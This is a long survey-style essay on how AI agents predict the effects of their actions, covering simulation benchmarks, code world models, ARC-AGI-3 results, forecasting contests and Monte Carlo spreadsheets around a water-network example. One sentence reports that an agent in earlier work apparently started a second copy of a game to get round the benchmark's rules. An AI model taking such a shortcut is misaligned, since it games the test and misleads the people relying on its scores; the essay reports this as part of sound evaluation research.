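An engine can calculate everything correctly and still favour the wrong action because one of its inputs is wrong. Suppose the water agent can supply the hospital through the old pipe, which is 1 kilometre long, or through a newer one that takes a 2-kilometre route. Both are 0.3 metres wide, and the water would flow at 1 metre per second. Engineers express the pressure lost to friction as a height of water in metres:

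h = f × (L / D) × v² / 2g

Here L is the pipe's length, D its diameter, v the speed of the water and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The friction factor f depends largely on how rough the inside of the pipe is.

Suppose the agent assumes f is 0.02 for both pipes, which is reasonable for pipes in good condition. The old pipe then loses 3.4 metres of pressure and the newer one loses 6.8. If the supply starts at 30 metres and the hospital needs 22, both routes work, and the old pipe looks better because it delivers 26.6 metres while the newer one delivers 23.2.

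But decades of rust have raised the old pipe's friction factor to 0.06. Its real loss is 10.2 metres, so the hospital gets 19.8 metres and runs short. The agent should have chosen the newer pipe. A hydraulic program would have given no warning, because its calculation was correct.

The two routes are equal when the old pipe's friction factor is 0.04. The agent therefore only needs to know whether the factor is above or below 0.04, and a pressure test during normal operation might be enough to tell.

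In a similar case from *PhysMent*, a scene contained two blocks of equal mass, one labelled low-friction and the other high-friction, and Kimi K2.5 had to say which would travel further after the same push. It pushed both and let two seconds pass. The low-friction block moved 0.1 metres and the high-friction block 4 metres, because the scene's builder had entered the wrong friction coefficients. The model wrote that this contradicted physics but still gave the simulator's answer. None of the 26 tools reports a friction coefficient, but the model could have estimated one by measuring how quickly each block slowed down.

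GPT-5.5 made a related mistake with a spinning disk. The question gave the disk's mass as 2 kilograms, but the simulator had calculated 3.14 kilograms from the disk's shape and density. The model treated the simulator's figure as verified and got an energy of 19.6 joules instead of 12.5.

*PDE-Agents* (2026) reports engineering simulations that finished successfully but gave physically wrong results because their material properties were made up.

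### Engineering software: running and being right

Engineers use finite-element programs, which divide a solid object into small pieces and calculate how forces pass between them, and programs such as OpenFOAM, which simulate flowing liquids and gases in a similar way. These simulators are much closer to what a serious plan would need than a simulated pool table is, but setting them up takes expertise.

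In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents could operate existing engineering simulators. One of their benchmarks, FoamBench, has 110 cases. In each case, the agent reads a short description of a fluid flow, writes the configuration files and runs OpenFOAM. It succeeds only if the resulting velocities and pressures closely match those from a reference run. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 96.4 per cent of cases, compared with 88.2 per cent reported for a system of several specialised agents.

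Feedback accounted for much of this success. Most cases need at least two calls to OpenFOAM's tools, one to divide the space into cells and one to calculate the flow. The agent succeeded in 71.8 per cent of cases when limited to two calls, and in 96.4 per cent when limited to ten, which let it correct its mistakes.

Removing access to OpenFOAM's tutorials also lowered the success rate, to 80.9 per cent. All 110 cases are variations on 11 standard problems adapted from those tutorials, so the benchmark is a weak test of how agents handle unfamiliar problems. The equations still apply to a new flow, but the agent may have no similar example to work from. Some failures occurred because agents copied an example's settings and missed a condition that the new description implied.

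FEABench is a harder benchmark, with 15 problems for COMSOL, a commercial simulator. It counts an answer as correct if it is within 10 per cent of the reference value. The best agents solved five problems. According to *PDE-Agents*, the best agent in the original FEABench study wrote executable commands 88 per cent of the time. That figure counts commands, not whole problems, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but clearly a lot of code ran without producing the right answer.

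Many benchmarks would miss this. Of the ten that Shi and Zhang list, only FoamBench and FEABench check the answer numerically. The others count a case as successful if the simulation runs to completion or a language model approves of it. On FoamBench, scores from the two kinds of check sometimes differed by about 20 percentage points.

Other work on fluid-flow agents finds the same gap. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) cites results for ChatCFD, an agent whose simulations ran in 82.1 per cent of cases but scored only 68.1 per cent for physical fidelity. *EasyFoam* (2026) scores completion, numerical soundness and the requested quantities separately, and every system tested completed more runs than it got right.

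FoamBench checks an agent's simulation numerically against a reference simulation, so an agent that reproduces the reference gets full marks even if the reference misrepresents the real flow.

Hamdi and colleagues set a different task, in which the agent writes the finite-element code itself and the researchers compare its output with that of a correct program. Working alone, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all three. No single agent had more than a 78.8 per cent chance of succeeding in all three. An agent could write three versions and keep the best only if it could tell which one was correct.

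An agent's own tests often fail to catch mistakes in its program. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted, many of which had passed the agents' own tests. In 28.5 per cent of cases, the tests contained the same mistake as the program. For example, Kimi K3 misread a parameter describing how a metal hardens as it deforms, then used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. The program passed all of those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

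Separating the two roles, so that GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code, raised the chance of three successes in three to 88.8 per cent. Both agents had a detailed specification of the physics, the method and the inputs. An agent planning something new may also have to write the specification.

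## Writing a simulator when none exists

If no existing program predicts how rust would travel when the flow in the old pipe reverses, the water agent could describe the pipe to a language model and ask what happens next, or have the language model write a program that predicts it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, treat these as separate approaches, because the language model is itself the world model in the first and only writes the world model in the second. A practical benefit of the program, *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, is that once written it can predict outcomes without further calls to the language model.

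### From a record of events to a program

To build a code world model, an agent starts with whatever written rules exist and a record of observed steps. Each step consists of a state, an action, and the state and reward that followed. The language model then writes functions that define the state, list the legal actions, and compute the next state and the reward. For the rust problem, the state could be the amount of rust in each ten-metre stretch of pipe, and the legal actions would be turning the valves that operators can reach. The next-state function would compute how the water moves the rust, and the reward would fall as rust reached the hospital.

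The record also provides the tests. The agent replays each recorded action in the program and compares the prediction with what really happened. If the log shows that rust travelled 60 metres in the minute after somebody opened a hydrant, and the program predicts 40, the language model sees both figures and revises the code. In pseudocode:

```
program = write_program(rules, record)

while some test fails and budget remains:
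    step = a recorded step that program gets wrong
    program = repair(program, step)

while the goal is not reached:
    action    = tree_search(program, state)
    predicted = program.next_state(state, action)
    state     = do(action)            # in the real environment
    if state differs from predicted:
        add the step to record and repair program
```

Some systems leave out the final check and keep the program they started with.

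The usual planner is Monte Carlo tree search. From the current state, it simulates a sequence of actions, favouring those that have scored well or have rarely been tried. When it reaches a new state, it adds that state to the tree and estimates its value, often by simulating random actions until the task ends. It then updates the average score of every action that led there. After many rounds, the planner takes the action that the search favours.

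A search with a thousand rounds of 20 steps each would need 20,000 predictions. If a language model took one second per prediction, the search would take more than five hours. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found that their programs were roughly 10,000 to a million times faster than querying a language model. At 10,000 times faster, the same search would take two seconds.

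Two groups proposed the method independently in 2024. WorldCoder learns the rules of simple grid worlds by acting in them. It keeps several candidate programs and usually repairs one that passes many tests, but occasionally repairs one of the others. GIF-MCTS, by Dainese and colleagues, is short for "generate, improve and fix with Monte Carlo tree search". It uses tree search both to find a good program and to plan with it. At each point in the search for a program, the language model can write new lines, improve a program after seeing one of its wrong predictions, or fix a crash after seeing the error message.

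Dainese and colleagues tested both systems on 18 standard control tasks, with about ten recorded attempts at each. They scored each program on every recorded step, giving equal weight to correctly predicting the next state, the reward and whether the task had ended. With GPT-4 Turbo, GIF-MCTS averaged 91 per cent on tasks with a fixed list of actions, but only 40 per cent on tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn each joint of a simulated body. On a separate monster-fighting game, a program that was 71 per cent accurate gave the planner less than a third of the benefit of the true rules. More attempts at repair produced a perfect program, and the planner did as well with it as with the real game.

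### New games with written rules

Those experiments covered worlds with no opponents, randomness or hidden information. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to two-player games, some with dice or hidden cards. The Google DeepMind team used ten games, including four they invented so that no language model could have seen them in training.

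For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the written rules and records of five matches, then wrote the simulator. A planner used it to run 1,000 simulations before each move. The planner's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, with the same rules and records. The two players therefore differed in whether the model chose the moves or wrote a program for a planner to search.

The player with the simulator beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, the exception being an invented card game called Hand of War. In the five games with nothing hidden, including new versions of chess and tic-tac-toe, it beat Gemini every time. It also played about as well as a planner that had the game's real code.

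One of the nine successes says little about the simulator. In gin rummy, even after 500 calls to the language model, the program got more than a fifth of its test steps wrong. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's complicated scoring, which has several stages. The planner still did better than Gemini, but mainly because Gemini was a very weak player that often forfeited by failing to give a valid move in time. (The reverse can also happen: *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that a simulator can pass its tests and still lose games.)

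In games with hidden cards, the planner can't simulate the next move without knowing what the opponent holds. Lehrach and colleagues had the language model write a second program that takes the player's own cards and everything the player has seen, and returns a complete possible history of the game, including the hidden deal. A test runs that history through the simulator and checks that it produces exactly what the player saw. During the game, the planner samples many such histories and searches for a move that does well across them.

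The test rules out impossible deals but does not check that likely deals come up more often than unlikely ones. In poker, an opponent who raises probably has a good card, but a program could pass the test without accounting for this.

In the main experiments, the records used to build the simulator revealed the hidden cards, although the players never saw them during a match. The researchers then withheld the hidden cards from the records too. The simulator now had to pass only two kinds of test: the guessed history had to reproduce what the player saw, and the program had to run without crashing. The written rules were meant to prevent a simulator with a meaningless hidden world that happened to fit the observations. Accuracy fell, and in the bargaining game the guessed histories matched only 67 per cent of new observations. The planner still beat or matched Gemini.

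Nobody had written about the four invented games, so the agent had no record of good play to copy when it predicted the results of moves. That answers part of premise 2. But the agent had a complete and correct rulebook, while the water agent has no such rules for how rust behaves.

### Games without instructions

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must learn the rules by acting. Its simulator starts as an empty program that predicts nothing will change. The agent takes a few random actions, and the language model rewrites the program to fix the predictions that were wrong. The agent also writes general-purpose actions such as "move onto", so it can plan in large steps before working out the individual key presses. It solved harder puzzles that WorldCoder could not, although people still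 had to describe the goal.

In ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games mentioned earlier, the player isn't told the goal either. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nothing on the screen explains what the keys do. The designers avoided words, numbers and resemblance to existing games, and they checked that random play would almost never solve a level beyond the introductory one. They included a game only if at least two out of ten human testers completed it on first sight. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private.

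The fewer actions an agent takes, the higher its score. If the median human who finished a level took h actions and the agent takes a, its score for that level is (h/a)², capped slightly above 100 per cent. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Experiments in the game count as actions, but thinking and running code do not, so an agent can rehearse a move in a simulator without lowering its score.

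When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. In May, Rodionov reported much higher scores on the public games from an agent that wrote its own simulator. The agent, OpenAI's coding program Codex, kept separate Python files for the game's rules, for reconstructing and drawing the screen, and for planning.

A checking program replayed every recorded action and required the simulator to reproduce all 4,096 cells of each resulting screen. Another program carried out plans one action at a time and stopped as soon as the real screen differed from the prediction. Rodionov also repeatedly prompted the agent to simplify its code, on the theory that a simpler program that fits the same evidence is more likely to work on the next level. For example, the agent might replace separate rules for a red block and a blue block moving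 right with one rule for all blocks.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 games and scored 58 per cent on average. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41 per cent. The results showed that an agent could work out a game's rules, write them as a program and plan with it, but they did not show which parts of the design were responsible for the scores.

### Removing the simulator

In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested the parts by adding them one at a time. There were four variants:

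- **Textual.** The agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable.** It must also maintain a simulator and planning code.
- **Simplification.** It also receives regular prompts to simplify them.
- **Verification.** It also receives templates and checking programs, and must make the simulator reproduce every recorded screen.

Each variant played all 25 public games once with each combination of model (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and reasoning effort (two levels). The agents could not start a second copy of a game, which one agent had apparently done in earlier work. The table gives the average score, with the cost in brackets. Cost is measured in millions of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), weighted by price.

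| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (81) | 33.54 (66) | 30.60 (127) | 39.16 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 (98) | 44.72 (104) | 53.10 (177) | 53.72 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

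Requiring a permanent simulator changed the score by −0.62, +4.05, −7.69 and −2.81 points, in row order. The requirement clearly helped in only one of the four settings and seemed to do harm with GPT-5.5. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game.

The textual agents could still run Python, however, so they could write a short script to search for a route, use it and throw it away. The experiment therefore compares a permanent simulator with code written as needed, and does not test how well an agent would do with no code at all. A 2026 competition on the same benchmark produced similar evidence. According to ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, one winning team found that its hand-made tools hurt the model, which did better when it improvised its own code.

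Simplification raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest one, where the agent may have been simplifying a theory that was still wrong. Verification scored highest in all four settings, beating simplification by 0.62 to 8.56 points, and used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual variant. Part of its lead may come from the templates, which Rodionov added at the same time as the checks.

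With only one attempt per game, most of these margins are uncertain. In one game, the verification agent using GPT-5.5 at extra high effort got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.76, while the textual agent scored 90.56. That game lowered the verification agent's average by about 3.4 points, more than its final lead over the textual agent. The consistent ranking is better evidence, because if all four variants were equally good, a variant named in advance would have only a 1 in 256 chance of coming first all four times.

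Using a stronger model or more reasoning often raised the score more than changing the variant did. The average score across the four variants rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest. With GPT-5.5, raising the reasoning effort improved the textual agent's score by 13.7 points and used 8 per cent more tokens. Adding the simulator, simplification and verification at the lower effort improved the score by 6.8 points and more than tripled token use. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. Access to a verified program raised the score of a very small model by 29 points, but the gain for a model about sixty times larger was within the noise. The larger model was already close to the maximum score, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

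The same thing happened when Rodionov ran the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. At extra high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97 and the textual agent 92.34. At maximum effort, both completed all 183 levels. The verification agent scored 98.77 and the textual agent 95.97, and the textual agent took 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification agent still used about three times as many tokens as the textual agent. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, so its training data might have included them, although Rodionov hid the names of the benchmark and the games.

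### The same games without code

The official tests of ARC-AGI-3 come closer to showing what a language model can predict on its own. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the semi-private games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of the attempts the two models made at the public games to find out why they scored so low.

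Both models often identified what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus identified that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to point the container the right way and then pour. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply.

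The two models' typical mistakes differed. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. It completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed without knowing the real rule, but the next one couldn't, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and often mentioned the right one, but had trouble committing to it. In a game based on reflections, it described the mirror effect but then went on to consider Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

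This looks like strong support for premise 3. The models could describe what they observed, but they could not turn it into a world model for choosing actions.

Memory was also part of the problem, though. The official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but the change involved no new training or tools. Rodionov's textual agent scored 96 per cent on the same games with the same model. That agent also had Python, files and more detailed instructions, so code probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, but nobody has measured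 how much.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) also found that memory mattered. Coding agents scored 18 points higher when they could use code to search a complete log of the game than when they had no log. Extra tools for writing notes added little.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than any of these models had in the official tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games from two set-ups. In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The other set-up, called the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between actions and condensed long conversations. Astra's best score there was 99.9 per cent, and it scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

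Neither set-up gave Astra a way to run code. ARC Prize's testing policy is to enable no tools by default, including code execution, and to declare any exception. The official harness, described in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, accepts only a game action as the model's output. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could run tools behind its own interface, where the testers would not see them. Nothing in the Astra results suggests that OpenAI did so.

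Astra's notes suggest that it worked instead in a compact notation, somewhere between algebra and code, which it made up for each game. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and whether it was carrying anything. Another listed three changes to make in order: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. ARC Prize says that other models have written similar notes but that Astra's were unusually precise and dense.

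Such compact notes may ease the bottleneck that probably limited planning in the older models discussed above. Like a Python simulator, the notes are outside the network, but they can't compute anything, so the network still has to work out what each action will do.

In a separate test with the PRO-LONG harness, Astra did have a sandbox for running code and built simulators in it. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with the real screen. These programs cover several of the steps in the pseudocode above. ARC Prize doesn't give a score for this test, so it is unclear how much the programs helped.

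### What this does to premise 3

Premise 3, that language models cannot do counterfactual simulation, no longer looks tenable as a general claim. Astra had no instructions, simulator or earlier examples of the semi-private games, yet it chose actions more efficiently than most of the people who completed the games. It could hardly have done this by trial and error, because failed trials count against the score.

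ARC Prize reports Astra's scores and some of its notes, but not how often it correctly predicted the next screen. Any single move could have come from recognising which kind of action the puzzle called for, rather than from predicting the result. But that explanation is unconvincing for ordered plans that depend on the exact lengths and positions of objects in a new game.

LeCun could more convincingly reply that reasoning about a grid of coloured cells is close to manipulating symbols, which he already accepts language models do well. ARC Prize similarly says that its benchmark's games are deterministic and closed-ended, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and everything that can affect the outcome is in the game's code. The designers also made sure that people could work out the rules, usually within minutes.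 A player who loses can restart the level by using some extra actions, so the results don't show that a model could carry out a plan that has to work the first time.

The evidence from less tidy environments is weaker, for written simulators as well as unaided models. The programs in the 2024 study were much worse at continuous movement than at choosing from a list of actions. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write simulators for old Atari games, which contain hidden conditions and enemies that move unpredictably. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, its program predicted the player's exact position eight frames ahead for 48.7 per cent of the actions the agent chose, compared with 0.3 per cent for an earlier method. If the errors were independent, five such predictions in a row would all be correct less than 3 per cent of the time. The language model was also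 given a file describing the layout of the maze.

A stronger model would probably write better simulators for these games, since neither study used a model nearly as strong as Astra. But so far, agents have written their best simulators for the kind of world where the strongest model can already manage without one. For messier physical problems, Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the generated program call an existing physics engine. The water agent could use EPANET to calculate the pressures and write only the code that models rust. It would still need a source for the rules about rust, because its logs only cover water flowing in the usual direction. A program could reproduce every entry in those logs and still be wrong about how much rust comes loose when the flow reverses.

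## Supplying facts and uncertain numbers with search and spreadsheets

The water agent could look online for the rules about rust that its logs don't contain. It might find a data sheet for the pipe and a laboratory study of how fast water has to move to lift rust off iron, and take numbers for the simulator from both. It might also find what share of pipes of that age split in a typical year. This base rate, the frequency of an event across many similar cases, is a sensible first guess when the agent knows little about its own pipe. An engineer's report on a similar network might describe a danger that the agent hadn't considered.

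None of this shows what happens when the water in this pipe runs backwards, so the agent still needs a model.

### Forecasting with search

Forecasting contests are the best available test of how well agents turn facts from the web into predictions. Researchers who ask about past events can score the answers at once, but they have to stop the agent from finding the outcome online.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models with 287 yes-or-no questions as they stood on 1 July 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agents could search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before that date. They could also search the live web, where a separate language model checked each page and withheld it if it contained later information or the timing was unclear. This checking model had access to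 neither the question nor the answer, and it withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages. When the researchers repeated 3,087 of its checks with more reasoning, they found 14 pages that it should have withheld.

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Wang and colleagues converted the average score B into an index, 100 × (1 − √B). A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

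Search raised the scores of all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 54.3 to 58.4. For 54 of the questions, the researchers could compare the agents with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. Every model did worse than the market without search, but six of the eight finished between 1.8 points below it and 2.7 above when they could search. Leakage probably doesn't explain much of the improvement, because the archive alone produced about four-fifths of it.

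Search also returns other people's mistakes. Before one film opened, for example, every box-office forecast was too high, and the agents adopted the consensus. Overall, search took the agents from worse than a constant 50 per cent forecast to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11.

Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid the leakage problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a tournament on such questions in early 2026, with 173 AI forecasters and 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the AI forecasters. The combined forecasts of the ten best AI forecasters trailed those of the professionals by 1.25 points per question, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*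 (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points for summer 2026, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had significantly beaten the market price that came with the question, so a system could do well on market questions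 by staying close to that price. The Metaculus comparison avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and machines answered the same questions in the same months. It also suggests that agents with search now forecast about as well as the best people.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

An accurate forecast, like the pump logs, can mislead an agent about what its own action would change. Suppose a search finds 100 towns that reversed the flow in an old main, and the pipe split within a week in 25 of them. An earthquake had cut off the usual supply in 80 of the 100 towns, which is why they reversed the flow, and 24 of the splits happened there. Only one pipe split in the other 20 towns, so the overall rate of one in four probably overstates the risk for a town that hasn't had an earthquake.

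The earthquake is a common cause: it led towns to reverse their mains, and it also weakened the pipes. If the agent hears only that some town has reversed a main, 25 per cent is the right forecast that the pipe will split. If the agent is deciding whether to reverse one itself, in a place where the chance of a recent earthquake is 1 per cent, the right figure is

P(split | do(reverse)) = 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05.

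This calculation works only if the agent thinks of earthquakes and the records include them. It also requires some towns to have reversed a main already, since the 0.30 and the 0.05 come from their records.

Few tests of this ability exist. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tried conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. He also describes a possible way to get causal forecasts by asking for a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. Nobody has published a study of how well this method works, and it can only adjust for conditions that somebody has listed.

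Causal forecasts are hard to score in the real world because only one version of events takes place. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. In pilots, they gave a civilization 500 gold or made it a republic. They report that all nine models had a small average gain from taking the change into account, but they describe these pilots as demonstrations.

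Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a much larger test, with 475 Freeciv games, 11 kinds of change and 11 models. From a saved position, the game continued once with the change and once without, and the model had to predict the difference. One of the scores, called capture, measures whether it got the size of the effect right:

capture = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − real effect|) / (sum of |real effect|)

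Capture is 1 for an exact prediction and 0 for a prediction of no effect. If a change increases a quantity by 10 and the model predicts an increase of 25, capture is −0.5, even though the model predicted the right direction.

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. But in the main setting, all 11 had negative capture scores, meaning they would have done better by predicting no change. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08. The models mostly overreacted, and they changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, which made little or no difference to the game, as for real ones. GLM-5.3 was the best at ordinary forecasts of quantities but ranked eighth at predicting the direction of an effect.

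GPT-5.6 Sol's capture score rose from −0.60 to 0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it a tool-assisted harness and a manual containing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Because of chance events in the game, even a forecaster with complete knowledge would score only about 0.39. In a smaller test, Sol predicted effects best when it wrote a simulator and ran it 50 times. They did not test GPT-6 Astra, which might do better unaided. Still, their results suggest that an agent can forecast events as well as a professional but estimate the effects of its own actions poorly, and that an external world model can improve those estimates.

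### A spreadsheet with uncertain numbers

Search often produces a range rather than a single number, and a scenario spreadsheet can show how that range affects a decision. In the earlier example, the hospital district's tank holds 600 cubic metres.

1. **List the variables.** These are the district's demand, the inflow through the old pipe, and the time needed to repair the burst main.
2. **Give each one a range.** Demand is 45 to 55 cubic metres an hour, inflow is 20 to 40, and the repair takes 10 to 40 hours. For simplicity, every value in a range is equally likely.
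3. **Write down the dependencies.** The tank lasts 600 / (demand − inflow) hours, and the plan works if that is longer than the repair.
4. **Draw values repeatedly.** The spreadsheet picks a random value for each variable, such as a demand of 52, an inflow of 27 and a repair of 30 hours. The tank would last 24 hours, so this draw is a failure. The spreadsheet does this thousands of times and counts the successes.
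5. **Test the sensitivity.** The agent fixes one variable at different values, runs the draws again and sees how far the answer moves.

Steps 1 to 4 make up a Monte Carlo run. The plan succeeds in only about 69 per cent of draws, even though with the middle value of every range the tank lasts 30 hours and the repair takes 25.

The sensitivity test shows that the agent should try to measure the inflow first. Raising the inflow from 25 to 35 increases the chance of success from 48 to 91 per cent. Moving demand across the same share of its range, from 52.5 down to 47.5, only increases it from 61 to 77 per cent.

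The answer also depends on the agent choosing ranges that reflect its uncertainty, and language models can make theirs too narrow. Lee and colleagues cite *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which analysed forecasts for Freeciv worlds with sudden shocks such as wars and conquests. For each civilization's treasury, the model gave a level that the real figure should have had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below. In forecasts made 180 or more turns ahead, the real figure fell below that level about half the time.

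### Five steps and a shared cause

Suppose the plan needs two motorised valves to open, two pumps to start and a pressure sensor to work. If each independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the plan succeeds 59 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it succeeds 33 per cent of the time.

But all five steps need electricity. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a power cut that would stop them all. How this changes the answer depends on whether the agent's figures for the individual steps already include power cuts.

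| Success rate of each step | Independent steps | Power cut is an extra risk | Power cut already included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 56% | 72% |
| 80% | 33% | 31% | 40% |

If the figures leave out power cuts, the plan's chance of success falls from 59 per cent to 0.95 × 59 = 56 per cent. If they include them, each step must work about 94.7 per cent of the time when the power is on, since 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.9. The plan then succeeds 0.95 × 0.947⁵ = 72 per cent of the time, which is higher than 59 per cent because some failures now happen together, leaving more occasions when nothing fails.

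The effect is reversed for backups. If one pump is enough and the two are independent, at least one starts 99 per cent of the time. If they share a power supply, and the 90 per cent figure includes power cuts, that falls to about 95 per cent. An agent that wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the risk of neither pump starting by a factor of about five.

A Monte Carlo run can handle the power cut by drawing it first and then drawing the five steps, but only if somebody has included the power cut in the spreadsheet. The tank spreadsheet, for example, has no row for the pipe splitting. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the pipe splits at once and supplies nothing. The plan's real chance of success is then about 50 per cent rather than 69 per cent.

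More draws won't reveal this, because they only bring the estimate closer to the spreadsheet's own answer of 69. Ten thousand draws give an estimate within about one percentage point of that answer, and a million within about a tenth of a point. Sensitivity analysis doesn't help either, because it only varies what is already in the spreadsheet.

### Wrong sums and wrong models

Spreadsheet software rarely makes arithmetic errors, so an agent's mistakes tend to be in what it asks the software to calculate. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on building 101 financial models from scratch. The best agent passed 16 per cent, but a pass required good layout and documentation as well as correct numbers. On numbers alone, the best agent answered every question correctly in 59 per cent of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45 per cent of the hardest.

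The researchers also worked out why the numbers were wrong:

- **Misread instructions (44 per cent).** Some agents paid staff a full month's salary twice a month.
- **Poor professional judgement (28 per cent).** Some compared a profit figure that included other income with a budget that excluded it.
- **Blank or broken files (15 per cent).** Some workbooks had empty answer cells or formulas that produced errors.
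- **Mistakes in building the model (11 per cent).** One agent recorded a tax payment as money coming in.
- **No sense check (2 per cent).** One agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100 per cent, which made the market about 50 times too large.

Stronger models mostly avoided the building and delivery mistakes, which accounted for 13 per cent of the wrong attempts by Claude and GPT agents and 47 per cent of those by the other agents, but they were no better at reading the instructions or using professional judgement. In the task that the researchers describe in most detail, agents had to model a company's accounts for every day of ten years and answer 130 questions. Only one agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, answered them all correctly. Seven others answered one question with the company's total share capital, 933.6 million, instead of the change in it, 26.4 million. An agent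 using Kimi K3 replaced the daily model with a monthly one.

A workbook can also be mostly right but unusable. In the financial modelling tasks of *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the older Claude Opus 4.6 filled in about 90 per cent of the required cells correctly but got only 34 per cent of the workbooks completely right. When asked to find and repair errors in an existing workbook, it fully succeeded 12 per cent of the time. In one case, it used textbook formulas but pointed them to the wrong rows.

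These tasks came with instructions and a known answer. An agent with an unprecedented plan has no such instructions, so it can't misread them, but it has to decide for itself what belongs in the spreadsheet. Stronger models are not yet better at the kind of judgement this requires.

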